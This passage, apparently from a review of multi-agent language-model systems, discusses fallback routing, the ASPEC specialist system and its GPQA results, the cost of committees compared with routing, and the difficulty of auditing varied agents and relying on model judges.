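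One specialist's code had been cut short and could not run, so the generic fallback handled all 45 validation requests for the writing task and scored 61.9. The search then rewrote the program, and the score rose to 76.4. The fallback kept the system working, but that required only a simple backup, not a diverse set of specialists.

Routing offers little protection against a specialist's ordinary mistakes, such as using the wrong formula for a mathematics question, because no other agent gives an answer that could reveal the error. Chen and colleagues did not test new kinds of request, for which the router might have no suitable specialist.

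### Specialists that keep what they learn

ASPEC, the system in Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems*, keeps up to five specialists and gives each a memory. A language model first creates candidates such as a physicist or a programmer and combines some of them. The system then chooses the set that maximises

sum of all the specialists' average scores + sum of the best score in each cluster,

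where a cluster contains specialists with similar embeddings. A specialist counts twice if it is the best of its kind in the set and once otherwise. This rewards both accuracy and variety, much as a quality-diversity search does. But Vu and colleagues did not compare it with simply choosing the five highest scorers.

The chosen specialists practise on training questions and store lessons from their attempts. For each new question, a small neural network determines whether to keep the current team or have a language model assemble another. The table shows results on the graduate science benchmark GPQA with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

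| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 56.3% |
| No specialists | 57.4% |
| One specialist | 58.8% |
| Up to five specialists | 62.8% |
| Up to ten specialists | 60.9% |
| Up to five specialists, without memory | 61.4% |

Several specialists did better than one, but adding more did not keep helping. Vu and colleagues suggest that with ten specialists, each gets too little practice. ASPEC's advantage over other systems was smaller, and the closest of them scored 61.5%.

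The paper also has evidence on new tasks and new models. A team whose specialists had trained only on another benchmark matched or slightly outperformed the full system on programming and general-knowledge questions. This suggests that the specialists' advice transfers, but it also makes the benefit of specialisation less clear. If specialists trained on mathematics work well for programming, much of the gain may come from generally useful advice.

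ASPEC improved GPQA scores by 5.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 points with Llama 3.3 70B, so the method works with more than one model. Testing whether a finished team still performs well after a change of model would require replacing only the model and keeping the specialists and their memories fixed. The test would also need a single-agent comparison to show whether variety makes performance more robust to the change.

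### What a group costs

A committee has to run every member on every question. In the earlier example, if each agent costs the same, a committee of three agents with 65% accuracy costs about 2.9 times as much per correct answer as one agent with 70%, even when the three agents' errors are independent. A judge adds more calls. The 2024 committee reviewed each proposed fix up to ten times, which meant up to 100 reviews per issue with ten agents.

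Routing can be much cheaper because not every agent has to answer. On GPQA, ASPEC cost $1.38 to train and $0.88 to run, the latter roughly the same as a majority vote over repeated answers. Without its specialists, the cost rose to $2.26 because the system assembled more complicated teams.

A fair comparison would give the best single agent the same budget as the group, which it could use to answer each question several times and vote, or to spend longer on each question. This comparison matters most when adding variety means including weaker agents, as it did in many of Chen's groups.

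Varied agents also take more work to audit. Someone responsible for five designs has to understand the tools each one uses and how each one fails. On CORE-Bench, finding differences that didn't show up in the accuracy scores required inspecting individual runs. With a router, the auditor also has to check where each kind of request goes, since changing one description can send requests to a different specialist.

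Automating the audit with another language model brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Agreement among judges isn't a safe substitute for checking either. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.
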